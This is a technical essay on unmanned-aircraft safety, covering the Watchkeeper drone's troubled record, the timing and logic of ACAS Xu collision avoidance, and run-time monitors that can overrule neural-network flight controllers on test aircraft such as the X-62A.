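The Army lost two more aircraft in 2017, in accidents that exposed weaknesses in the flight control system and in cold-weather operation, according to Janes. Another crashed at Akrotiri, in Cyprus, in October 2020, reportedly after the power supply to its electronics failed (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Thales Watchkeeper WK450 Mk 1 WK044, Wednesday 14 October 2020*). In May 2022, another went into the Mediterranean after taking off from the same base.

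Watchkeeper was supposed to enter service in 2010. In September 2021, according to *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*, the Ministry had fully accepted only 908 of the system's 1,910 requirements, or 48 per cent, and all ten of the Army's key requirements remained undelivered. David C was the manager responsible for keeping Watchkeeper in service between 2020 and 2022. His account to Parliament is harsh and he was plainly frustrated with the programme, but the acceptance figures are specific.

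In November 2024 the British government announced that it would retire its Watchkeeper fleet. In the subtitle of *Watchkeeper drones scrapped*, Drone Wars UK asked whether anyone would learn the lessons. Garwood had drawn one in 2016: he thought people who had never piloted a manned aircraft could fly unmanned ones successfully, but only within an organisation run by experienced aviators. He found the Watchkeeper programme short of them "at every turn".

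## Collision avoidance: who acts when seconds remain

On its last approach, Watchkeeper WK006 flew for almost a minute with a false record that its crew could have cleared. When two aircraft are on course to collide, there is often less time than that to act. A ground controller spends part of it waiting on the control link, thinking and talking with air traffic control.

A pilot in a cockpit avoids other traffic largely by looking for it, but an unmanned aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system. The system finds nearby aircraft from the signals they transmit or by radar, which also detects gliders and other aircraft that transmit nothing. Software turns the sensor readings into a track, predicts where the other aircraft (the "intruder") is going, and works out how to keep away from it.

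### Two stages, two kinds of authority

Detect and avoid has an early stage and a late one. The early stage aims to keep aircraft "well clear" of each other, which pilots used to judge by eye and engineers have had to define in numbers. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) gives the definition for cruising flight. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when they are within 450 feet vertically, would pass within 4,000 feet horizontally on their present courses, and are about 35 seconds or less from meeting. The late stage only has to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

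The table describes the stages in ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for larger unmanned aircraft. The timings come from *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023), which reports a NASA test of the sister system for helicopters.

| | Staying well clear | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Begins | About 90 seconds before the closest approach | About 30 seconds before |
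| What the ground controller sees | Headings and climb rates to avoid | A manoeuvre to fly, called a resolution advisory |
| Clearance from air traffic control | Normally needed | Not needed |
| Who responds | The ground controller | The ground controller or the autopilot |

The early stage is level 2 on the PACT scale, because the system advises and a person chooses. An advisory that the ground controller flies by hand is harder to classify. Formally it is also level 2, because the aircraft does nothing until somebody acts. But pilots are expected to comply at once unless that would be unsafe, so the computer has more or less made the decision and the person carries it out.

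### A time budget

The figures in this example are invented but close to real ones. An unmanned aircraft's radar detects an intruder 4 nautical miles ahead, and the two are closing at 300 knots, which leaves 48 seconds before they meet. The avoidance manoeuvre takes 20 seconds.

| | Ground controller decides | On-board system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft meet | 48 s | 48 s |
| Building a reliable track | −5 s | −5 s |
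| Link delay, down and up | −2 s | – |
| Ground controller's decision | −15 s | – |
| Talking to air traffic control | −10 s | – |
| Left for the manoeuvre | 16 s | 43 s |

The ground controller is 4 seconds short. A perfect link would leave 18 seconds, which is still too few, so a faster radio would not solve the problem. Removing only the call to air traffic control would leave 26 seconds, and removing only the ground controller's thinking time would leave 31. The human delays therefore matter more than the link delay, and the ground controller's decision is the longest of them.

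The other solution is to detect the intruder sooner. Each extra mile of radar range adds 12 seconds at this closing speed, so a third of a mile would make up the shortfall. That would not be enough with faster traffic. At 500 knots, the aircraft close 4 miles in 29 seconds. This leaves an on-board system 24 seconds, but the ground controller's command would take effect about 3 seconds after the aircraft had met.

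An aircraft that is 4 seconds short can still avoid a collision. A climb at 1,000 feet a minute gains about 250 feet in 16 seconds. That is enough to miss an intruder that holds its height, but it leaves little margin for altimeter error or for an intruder that also climbs.

Stroeve and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond to well-clear guidance, including the time spent coordinating with air traffic control. If that figure replaces the invented 25 seconds in the budget, 24 seconds remain, which is enough for the average ground controller but not for a slower one. The pilots took only about 2.8 seconds on average to respond to a resolution advisory, which would leave 38 seconds. Telling a person what to do saves most of the time that automation would save, as long as the person is watching and the link works.

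### How ACAS Xu chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS II, the system on today's airliners, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and picks the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough separation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rules became so entangled that even a small change required extensive analysis. The newer ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, replaces them with a table computed in advance.

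Each entry in the table for horizontal manoeuvres stands for a combination of seven variables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists them as the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It gives the choices as a weak or strong turn to either side, or no advisory. A separate table covers climbs and descents, because a single table for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres would be too large to compute. Even so, the tables take up 5 gigabytes, according to Stroeve and colleagues.

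The computer fills in the tables by dynamic programming, starting at the moment of collision and working backwards. Suppose, for example, that an aircraft can climb 100 feet in each 10-second step. In each step the intruder has a one-half chance of staying level and a one-quarter chance each of rising or sinking by 100 feet. The two aircraft collide if they are at the same height when time runs out. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an instruction to climb.

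| Height above intruder | One step left: wait | One step left: climb | Two steps left: wait | Two steps left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 500 | 260 | 195 | 80 |
| 100 feet | 250 | 10 | 70 | 12.5 |
| 200 feet | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

The computer fills in the "one step left" columns first. If an aircraft 100 feet above the intruder waits, it has a one-quarter chance of a collision, which gives an average penalty of 250. If it climbs, it is safe and the penalty is 10. The computer then uses these results to fill in the "two steps left" columns. From 100 feet, waiting brings a one-quarter chance of being level with the intruder (where the best choice has a penalty of 260), a one-half chance of staying at 100 feet (penalty 10) and a one-quarter chance of being at 200 feet (no penalty). The average is 70, so climbing, at 12.5, is much better.

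At 200 feet with two steps left, waiting carries the lower penalty. Some danger remains, but the aircraft can still climb in the next step if the intruder rises. The method therefore avoids many needless alarms without a special rule for them.

In flight, the on-board computer only has to look up the cost of each action and choose the lowest. Because sensors are imprecise, it averages each action's cost over the positions the aircraft might be in. In the example, suppose that with two steps left there is a 10 per cent chance that the true gap is 100 feet and a 90 per cent chance that it is 200. Waiting then costs 9.25 and climbing 10.25, so the aircraft waits. If the chance of the smaller gap rises to 20 per cent, waiting costs 16 and climbing 10.5, so it climbs.

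The real calculation also includes random delays in the pilot's response and extra penalties for strengthening or reversing an advisory. Designers must choose these penalties, as planners did in the earlier fuel example. Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months. During a flight, the software adds further penalties, for instance to discourage a descent close to the ground.

If both aircraft have a compatible system, one chooses its maneuver first and sends the other a restriction such as "do not turn left". Vertical maneuvers are easy to coordinate because one aircraft should go up and the other down. For turns, the correct directions depend on the geometry of the encounter. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, for example each to its own right, but when one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions.

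### When the aircraft acts by itself

The standards allow an automatic response only in the late stage, and even there it is optional. Smith and colleagues report that the standards always assume a manual response to well-clear alerts. European and American bodies developed the ACAS Xu standard, which dates from 2020. It allows an autopilot to fly a resolution advisory and the remote pilot to override it. Because the automatic response is optional, an aircraft can carry ACAS Xu and still not act on an advisory until the ground controller responds, which makes its advisories useless during a lost link.

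In NASA's test, the automatic system began its manoeuvre within one second of the advisory. The standards allow up to a second for data to come down the link and another for a command to go up, so a ground controller's override would normally arrive after the turn had started. For the first few seconds, the system is therefore operating at PACT level 5, even if the switch is labelled with a lower level. Overriding later is also dangerous, because the intruder may already be manoeuvring on the assumption that the unmanned aircraft will continue its turn.

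*A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) supports leaving the first response to people, since pilots could consistently meet the five-second limit for the first advisory. It gives less support for leaving later responses to them, because compliance dropped sharply when the system changed the target heading during a turn. Stroeve and colleagues report that pilots in this trial followed 94 per cent of initial horizontal advisories but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. An autopilot's compliance would not decline in this way.

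Smith and colleagues compared manual and automatic responses. Twelve helicopter pilots in a simulator each flew ten encounters by hand and ten with automatic manoeuvres that they could stop by moving the stick. There were no near mid-air collisions, and performance was about the same in both modes. Slightly more pilots preferred the automatic one. The similar performance is weak evidence of how a ground controller would respond if the alarm sounded during a telephone call, because the pilots sat in a cockpit with no link delay and no other work, and they knew that a conflict was coming.

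The pilots' refusals are more informative. Some rejected new horizontal advisories because they felt they had manoeuvred enough, which is a doubtful reason. Others stopped descending because the ground was too close. In a second NASA experiment, *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2023), pilots failed to comply fully with 10 to 18 per cent of advisories in most conditions, but with 40 per cent when hovering with the version of the system intended for remote pilots. That version treats the ground as another intruder and has no fixed height below which it stops ordering descents. The pilots did not like how low it sent them.

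Those refusals may have been needlessly cautious, since the software accounts for the ground. But an automatic system would have flown all of those descents. An aircraft that follows collision advisories without a pilot needs an independent check on its height, such as the ground collision avoidance system used on some fighters, and a rule for which system takes priority.

The crewed version suppresses advisories less selectively. It blocks all advisories to descend below 750 feet, and on the approach to land the pilot switches to a mode that warns of traffic but gives no advisories. This avoids needless alarms where aircraft routinely fly close together, but it also removes protection against a real conflict, and pilots have to remember to restore it afterwards.

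### Can an aircraft respond too quickly?

Simulations by Stroeve and colleagues give a good reason to hesitate before letting the on-board system take over both stages, even though the time budget suggests that it should. In 72 simulated encounters, pairs of unmanned aircraft with ACAS Xu flew towards each other, and modelled ground controllers followed the guidance exactly. In one encounter, the controllers took 14.5 seconds to respond to most updates, including time for air traffic control. The aircraft wavered a little, passed each other and flew about 16,800 feet farther horizontally than planned. When the delay was cut to 4.5 seconds, the aircraft kept turning away and turning back. They flew an extra 53,400 feet and never passed each other during the simulation.

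Stroeve and colleagues call this livelock, a computing term for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing. It happens because the well-clear guidance shows which headings to avoid but doesn't account for either aircraft's intended route, and the two systems don't coordinate at this stage. Each aircraft turns back towards its route as soon as the guidance allows, which restarts the conflict. When realistic sensor errors were added, the aircraft escaped the livelock in seven out of ten runs because the errors broke the symmetry.

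An actual ground controller or an air traffic controller would probably notice the pattern and stop it. Human judgement is therefore of some use in the early stage, even when a computer could respond faster. The researchers warn that an automatic system that strictly followed the well-clear guidance could repeat the pattern.

Long delays were still worse overall. When controllers followed both horizontal and vertical guidance and the sensors were perfect, the aircraft lost well-clear separation in 2.8 per cent of encounters with short delays and 9.7 per cent with long ones. Across all settings where controllers used the guidance, the figure ranged from about 1 to 28 per cent. The encounters were deliberately difficult, with every pair of aircraft on a collision course, but the researchers concluded that ACAS Xu was not very good at maintaining well-clear separation.

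Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, tested the effect of the delay more directly, using horizontal turns only. With sensor errors and ACAS Xu on both aircraft, well-clear losses occurred in 13.5 per cent of runs with a 1-second delay, representing an autopilot, 14.75 per cent with a 4-second delay, representing a quick remote pilot, and 38 per cent with a 12-second delay, representing a slow pilot who might be talking to air traffic control. Losses were much less frequent with the quick pilot than with the slow one, which agrees with the time budget, but using an autopilot instead of the quick pilot made little further difference.

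The same study proposed a controller that plans two minutes ahead and re-plans every second. It had no well-clear losses in those three settings and no near mid-air collisions in any setting. The comparison somewhat favors this controller, because it knew each aircraft's next waypoint and ACAS Xu did not. Sharing intentions may therefore improve the early stage more than removing the human from it.

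### Waiting for a late command

An on-board system may have time to wait for the ground controller before acting. In the time budget, 43 seconds remain once the aircraft has a track, and the manoeuvre takes 20, so the aircraft can safely wait 23. The ground controller takes 17 seconds to answer, or 27 with a call to air traffic control, which is too long. A sensible rule would leave the decision with the ground controller for 23 seconds and then pass it to the aircraft.

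Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, developed a system of this kind for links with a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. They call part of it "blending", a word that usually means mixing two commands with a factor α:

*command* = α × *pilot's command* + (1 − α) × *on-board command*

The factor α sets how the pilot and the computer share control. At 1 the pilot has full control, and at 0 the computer does. Tabassum and Bai mention α in their review of earlier work, but their own system does not calculate it. Leaving it out seems wise for collision avoidance. If the pilot commands a turn 30 degrees left and the computer commands one 30 degrees right, either turn might be safe, but blending them equally would send the aircraft straight at the intruder.

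Their system makes two separate decisions. While no command has arrived, it decides whether to wait. Like ACAS Xu, it relies on dynamic programming done before the flight, but the only choices are to wait or to evade. Evading scores zero. Each second of waiting scores

1 − min(1220/*d*, 122/*h*)

where *d* is the predicted horizontal miss distance and *h* the vertical separation, both in metres. If the aircraft would pass 2,440 metres apart with 61 metres of height between them, the fractions are 0.5 and 2. The smaller is 0.5, so waiting scores +0.5. If *d* falls to 610 metres, both fractions are 2 and waiting scores −1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the aircraft have enough separation in at least one direction.

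From the solution, Tabassum and Bai calculated a map of how long the aircraft could wait in each situation. Most values were between 5 and 10 seconds. The aircraft waits if the map allows at least 4 seconds and the aircraft predicts no loss of well-clear separation in the near future. Otherwise, the on-board system takes over.

When a late command arrives, the system checks whether it is still safe and, if so, carries it out. If not, it looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot wanted, such as a harder left turn. Failing that, it looks for one in the same plane of motion, so a left turn might become a right turn but not a climb. As a last resort, it takes any safe manoeuvre.

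Tabassum and Bai used 10,000 simulated encounters to compare this approach with plain switching, in which the on-board system acted whenever it needed a command and had none. The table gives the results for links with varying delays.

| | Switching | Waiting and matching |
|---|---|---|
| On-board system took over for lack of a command | 87,153 times | 10,278 times |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
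| On-board system overrode an available command | 7,564 times | Never |
| Unsafe late commands adapted | None | 68,019 |
| Average horizontal deviation from the route | 1,693 m | 1,689 m |

No near mid-air collisions occurred. On average, the system matched the pilot's preferred direction in 84 per cent of the adapted commands, and only the plane of the preferred manoeuvre in the rest.

The effect on safety is less clear. Tabassum and Bai report fewer encounters with a loss of well-clear separation than under switching, but a slightly higher probability of such a loss per flight hour. Both can be true because the probability is based on the number of points along the flight path with a loss, so a few long losses can outweigh many short ones. The share of points with a loss rose from about 0.016 to 0.019 per cent. They divided this share by the total hours simulated and classed the result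 as "remote" on an FAA scale. The division is hard to defend because doubling the number of simulations would halve the supposed risk without making any flight safer.

A fixed wait of 5 seconds did about as well as the map, although that test used a constant delay of 5 seconds, which made it easier. The study shows that an aircraft can use more of a pilot's commands without much loss of safety. But because the "pilot" was a computer model that chose its manoeuvres with the help of standard detect-and-avoid software, the study could not test whether a human's choices are better than the computer's, which would be the main reason for waiting.

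With switching, everyone can know who is in control. Under the matching scheme, a ground controller may order a gentle left turn and see a hard one several seconds later, with no obvious way to tell whether the aircraft adapted the command or has a fault. But switching can reverse a manoeuvre halfway through when the late command arrives. In one of Tabassum and Bai's examples, the on-board system took over twice in a single encounter. Matching seems better for the aircraft's path, provided the screen shows the ground controller what the aircraft changed and why.

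### When the rules of the air are not enough

Under the rules of the air, when two aircraft converge, the one with the other on its right gives way, and when two meet head-on, both turn right. An unmanned aircraft that follows these rules is predictable but can still come too close to another aircraft.

Downes and Chung's encounter model, described earlier, shows how this can happen. Its two aircraft start half a nautical mile apart, each flying at about 94 knots. Head-on, they would meet in under 10 seconds, so the model starts in the late stage. When the encounter began from a bearing of 234 degrees, both aircraft obeyed the rules and passed within 449 feet of each other. The model has only two dimensions, so they were in effect at the same height, and this counts as a near mid-air collision by the definition above. When the encounter began from 243 degrees, the emergency layer kept them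 1,788 feet apart.

The two cases had different starting positions, so the extra 1,339 feet may not all be due to the emergency layer. Near 238.5 degrees, between the two cases, the unmanned aircraft began to turn left and pass behind the other one, which may explain some of the gain. Running the 234-degree encounter twice, with and without an emergency turn, would be a fairer test.

In Downes and Chung's model, the outcome can change abruptly. They found five kinds of behaviour as they varied the geometry, including one in which the aircraft had too little room for the right turn the rules required. They also modelled an aircraft that misjudges the distance to the intruder or reacts late. If the error was too large, the avoidance behaviour never started.

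In a follow-up paper, Downes and Chung set a minimum horizontal separation of 500 feet and listed ways an avoidance manoeuvre can go wrong. The aircraft may fail to manoeuvre, or its manoeuvre may be the wrong one, too early, too late, too weak, too strong or in conflict with another manoeuvre. They also required that avoidance not rely on air traffic control. An emergency layer therefore needs authority to break the rules of the air and the aircraft's clearance, and the conditions for using that authority need as much care as the manoeuvre.

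### False alarms

Larger warning distances give people more time, but as NASA notes in a white paper on detect and avoid, they also cause more unnecessary manoeuvres. TCAS II has this problem in busy airspace, where aircraft often pass close to each other safely because their pilots can see one another.

Because collisions are so rare, most advisories are unnecessary even in a good system. Suppose, for illustration, that an unmanned aircraft would collide once in 100,000 flight hours without avoidance, and that its system catches every real threat and gives one advisory every 100 hours. Then 999 advisories out of 1,000 are unnecessary, and an aircraft that responds automatically makes 999 needless manoeuvres for each collision it prevents. Responding automatically is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 999 of those manoeuvres causes a collision with another aircraft. That is easy to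 achieve in empty airspace, but the risk should be calculated properly for a crowded approach.

A person could in principle filter out the false alarms. Evidence from NASA's simulators suggests that pilots do this well when they know something the system has not taken into account, and less well when they are tired of its updates. A ground controller who sees only the same track as the computer has little extra information to justify overruling it. A camera view, or a call from air traffic control saying that the intruder is about to turn, may provide a good deal more.

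### When the advisory contradicts air traffic control

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Katz and colleagues explain that the pilots of one followed an instruction from air traffic control that contradicted their TCAS advisory. One estimate from simulations is that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both respond to its advisories.

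The procedures now give a resolution advisory priority over air traffic control. Once air traffic controllers learn that an aircraft is responding to an advisory, they stop giving it instructions on separation. This suits an automatic system, since the aircraft can turn without asking anyone. It works less smoothly when the ground controller learns of the turn a second or more after it begins and then has to report it, perhaps while air traffic control is still issuing instructions. Delaying the report matters less than delaying the manoeuvre, but before the report arrives, the air traffic controller may direct a third aircraft into the way.

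In the early stage, the ground controller normally asks for a clearance first, but may skip the request if the conflict is too urgent, or start to turn if air traffic control takes too long to answer. This exception saves up to 10 seconds in the time budget, enough for the ground controller to succeed. It depends on the ground controller recognising that there is no time to ask. Stroeve and colleagues note that in one trial pilots lost well-clear separation because they spent too long coordinating.

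Once the danger that prompted an advisory has passed, the aircraft needs a clearance to return to its route. In Smith and colleagues' test, the automatic system waited until the guidance had cleared, added five seconds and flew back to its route, but the simulation had no air traffic control to ask. Returning too soon was another of the mistakes that led pilots to lose separation. To help with this part of the task, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, had remote pilots compare the usual display of headings and climb rates to avoid with one that offers guidance on a route. For an aircraft that responds automatically, a cautious arrangement would be to let it break away without permission, then hold a safe course until the ground controller has cleared the return.

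## Learned flight controllers under a trusted monitor

ACAS Xu looks up its advice in tables that engineers can inspect entry by entry. A neural network instead turns sensor readings into commands through a long chain of simple calculations, which may contain thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers, and a person can learn little by reading them.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network learns to fly by reinforcement learning. The network controls a simulated aircraft and receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the total reward. After thousands or millions of attempts it can be very skilful, but only at what the designers rewarded. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus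 on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that networks trained for dogfights consistently beat human pilots in simulation, where no rule stopped them from overloading the airframe. The engineers added structural limits before the dogfights in real aircraft.

That gap was easy to spot because fighter pilots know that aircraft can break. Other gaps may go unnoticed until the network encounters a situation nobody simulated, and flight testing is too slow to find them all.

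Run-time assurance works around this problem. Engineers cannot prove the network safe, so they give a simpler program, which they can verify, the authority to overrule it.

### The monitor, the safe set and the backup

The untrusted neural network outputs a command, such as a roll rate, many times a second. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude from the sensors and checks whether the command would keep the aircraft within a set of safe states. If so, the command goes to the flight controls unchanged. If not, a switch connects the flight controls to a backup controller, a simple program that flies a well-tested manoeuvre such as levelling the wings and pulling up. Once the danger has passed, the switch returns control to the network.

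The safe set is the hardest part to define, because an aircraft can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is exactly at the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast for any command to keep it from getting nearer. The safe set therefore has to leave out any state from which the aircraft can no longer stay within its limits.

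Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate this during the flight. Their software takes the aircraft's present state, simulates the backup manoeuvre from there, and works out

*safety value* = the smaller of (smallest margin during the manoeuvre, margin at the end)

The first margin might be the height above a floor. The second measures whether the manoeuvre ends in a condition the backup controller can hold, such as level flight. If the safety value is zero or more, the backup can still recover the aircraft. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers can verify the monitor without understanding the network.

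### How early the monitor must act

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second towards a height floor. The backup takes 0.5 seconds to take effect and then pulls up at 20 metres per second squared. Before it levels out, the aircraft loses

50 × 0.5 + 50² ÷ (2 × 20) = 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 metres

The monitor must therefore act at least 87.5 metres above the floor. At 100 metres per second this minimum rises to 300 metres, so a fixed trigger height would be too low for fast descents or needlessly high for slow ones.

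Even the figure of 87.5 metres is optimistic, because it is based on a constant descent rate during the delay. If a faulty network pushed the nose down in that half second and accelerated the aircraft downwards at 10 metres per second squared, the aircraft would lose about 102 metres of height. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, designers must allow roughly another 5 metres, because the aircraft may cross the trigger height just after a check. They have to assume the worst command the network could give until the backup takes over.

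Doubling the margin could cause repeated needless takeovers, and the crew may then switch the monitor off, as Watchkeeper crews did with their landing protections.

### A switch or a filter

A switch leaves the network in full control until the safety value reaches zero, then gives full control to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues preferred a filter, which searches for the safe command closest to the network's command. They wanted to run the first flight test of such a filter on a full-scale aircraft.

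The filter enforces a condition on how quickly the aircraft may use up its margin. If *h* is the margin and *k* is a positive number that the designers choose, the command must satisfy

*rate of change of h* + *k* × *h* ≥ 0

The margin is allowed to shrink quickly when it is large. As it gets smaller, it must shrink more slowly, and at zero it must not shrink at all.

In the descent example, *h* is the height above the floor that would remain after a pull-up. Without the half-second delay, the pull-up takes 62.5 metres, so *h* is 25 metres for an aircraft 87.5 metres above the floor. With *k* set to 1 per second, the condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 20 × (1 − *h*/50). The values in the table are for a network that commands a continued descent and an aircraft that is still descending at 50 metres per second at each height.

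| Height above floor | Height to spare | With a switch | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162.5 m | 100 m | Descent continues | Descent continues |
| 112.5 m | 50 m | Descent continues | Descent continues |
| 87.5 m | 25 m | Descent continues | Pull-up at 10 m/s² |
| 72.5 m | 10 m | Descent continues | Pull-up at 16 m/s² |
| 62.5 m | 0 m | Pull-up at 20 m/s² | Pull-up at 20 m/s² |

The filter acts earlier and more gently, so the aircraft would have slowed its descent long before the last row. The network also keeps any control that doesn't affect the margin. For example, it could continue turning the aircraft towards a target while the filter limits the descent.

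However, the filter needs an accurate model of how every command will change the margin, and it must solve an optimisation problem each time it runs. A switch is easier to verify because engineers need to check only the trigger and one manoeuvre, but control can pass rapidly back and forth between the network and the backup if the network flies the aircraft straight back to the limit each time it regains control. Some designs prevent this by latching, which keeps the backup in control until the aircraft meets a stated condition. Lost-link plans that wait for a steady signal before returning control work the same way.

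Singletary and colleagues used a third method, which blends the two commands. Blending is risky when the commands are opposite turns, as in collision avoidance. But in their method, the backup's share rises towards 100 per cent as the safety value falls to zero, so the backup has full control by the time the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe set.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighters

The F-16 already has a monitor of this kind, an automatic ground collision avoidance system that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Singletary and colleagues describe ground collisions as the leading cause of F-16 deaths. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may have blacked out or become disoriented.

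British pilots were reluctant to accept such an override when researchers proposed their "safety net". The American system is probably easier to accept because it acts only if the pilot is not already avoiding the crash and because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, the recovery is required not to harm the pilot, the aircraft or its components. The takeover also lasts only a few seconds, so a pilot who disagrees with it soon regains control.

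The system "has saved a number of lives", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of a briefing by Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School. This is strong evidence that brief takeovers can work in service. A full assessment would also count needless pull-ups and the crashes the system failed to prevent.

The record applies only partly to neural networks. Terrain stays still, engineers can map it in advance, and the right response is nearly always to climb. After the recovery, a pilot who has regained consciousness will normally fly away from the ground, but a network with a flaw in its training may dive at the same hillside again. A designer could treat each intervention as evidence that something is wrong and withdraw the network's authority after two or three.

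### The hazard analysis of 2022

Hobbs and colleagues examined what could go wrong when a monitor supervises a neural network on a real aircraft. They studied a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed leader. The wingman would be either the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it, or a similarly modified Learjet. Both aircraft carry a safety pilot.

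| Part | Its job | What can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Proposes pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands | The filter |
| Filter | Corrects commands that would bring the aircraft too close to the leader or outside the geofence | The envelope monitor and the safety pilot |
| Envelope monitor | Watches values such as airspeed, roll rate and load on the airframe, and orders a switch to the safety pilot if one passes its limit | The safety pilot can also order the switch |
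| Control selector | Connects either the filter or the safety pilot to the flight controls | Follows the envelope monitor |
| Safety pilot | Watches the leader and the instruments, ready to fly at any moment | Has the final say on safety in the wingman |

The network would have authority to fly the aircraft within the limits without anyone approving individual commands, which is level 5 on the PACT scale. It would lose that authority in stages, first to the filter, which may change a command only slightly, and then to the safety pilot, who takes over completely.

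The filter must operate within the envelope monitor's limits. Otherwise, a hard turn away from the leader could trip the monitor, which would hand the aircraft to the pilot in the middle of the escape.

The researchers used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines every signal between the parts for four ways it could cause harm: it could be sent in the wrong circumstances, not sent when needed, sent too early or late, or sent for too long or too short a time. For each dangerous case, the analysts write down how it might happen and a requirement that would prevent it. The method suits a system made of programs and people because it can find accidents in which every component works as intended.

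| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends an unsafe command | The network has stopped sending commands | Use the network's last command in the calculation, or assume the present manoeuvre continues |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | A position report is wrong | Check reports against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | It gives a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots | Use the same units and format |
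| The filter sends no safe command | An engineer turned it back on when the aircraft was already past a limit | Warn the crew before they turn it on |
| The selector sends an unsafe command | The switch inside it is faulty | Default to the safety pilot |
| The envelope monitor does not switch to the pilot | The monitor is faulty | Tell the pilot, and default to the pilot |
| The pilot takes over too early | The pilot does not know the filter's limits well | Brief the limits before every test |

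Few of these failures have much to do with neural networks. Mismatched units and faulty switches can affect any avionics, and they could defeat the protection even if the filter's mathematics were perfect.

The envelope monitor's failure to switch is probably the most worrying case in the table. In this design the pilot's request for control goes through that monitor, so a fault there could block both the pilot's override and the automatic one. Defaulting to the pilot solves the problem only if the system detects the fault. A separate path from the pilot's switch to the selector would be safer.

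In the analysis, the researchers also identified "soft safety constraints", which the network should learn but the filter would not enforce. For example, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and stay out of the leader's jet wash. Crossing the wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it could cause a loss of control. The researchers left these rules to the safety pilot's judgement.

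Because the test was hypothetical, the analysis shows what could go wrong but not how often. It leaves the designers to set acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues mention an earlier test, Have Raider, in which the collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, while a safety pilot did the avoiding. A filter could run this way for many flights to measure how often it misses dangers or raises false alarms before anyone let it intervene.

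### The X-62A and its successors

Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in late 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The results of the dogfights are classified.

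Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the network and never needed to. This is encouraging, but 21 flights without a takeover are consistent with a true rate as high as one takeover in seven flights. The safety pilots may also have offered less protection than it seems. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft covered the last 2,000 feet in little over a second, leaving hardly any time to notice and correct a wrong turn. Much of the safety must have come from the simulations beforehand, the structural limits and the gradual build-up.

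The Air Force called the X-62A work the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) reports that NASA and Boeing had put neural networks into flight controls much earlier, with flight tests from 2006 to 2008. Those networks helped the controls adapt to damage and faults, so the Air Force's claim is fair only if it refers to networks that choose the manoeuvres, as the X-62A's did.

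In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on the same aircraft with a human pilot at the controls. Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. The filter's backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which it also used to keep the aircraft inside a geofence.

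The aircraft stayed within its height limits. In another test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick while the filter limited the load to 4 g. The commanded load stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft did not follow its commands perfectly. The mathematical guarantee assumes a simplified aircraft, a single point flying in still air, so engineers have to set the limit for a real aircraft with a margin below the load that would damage it.

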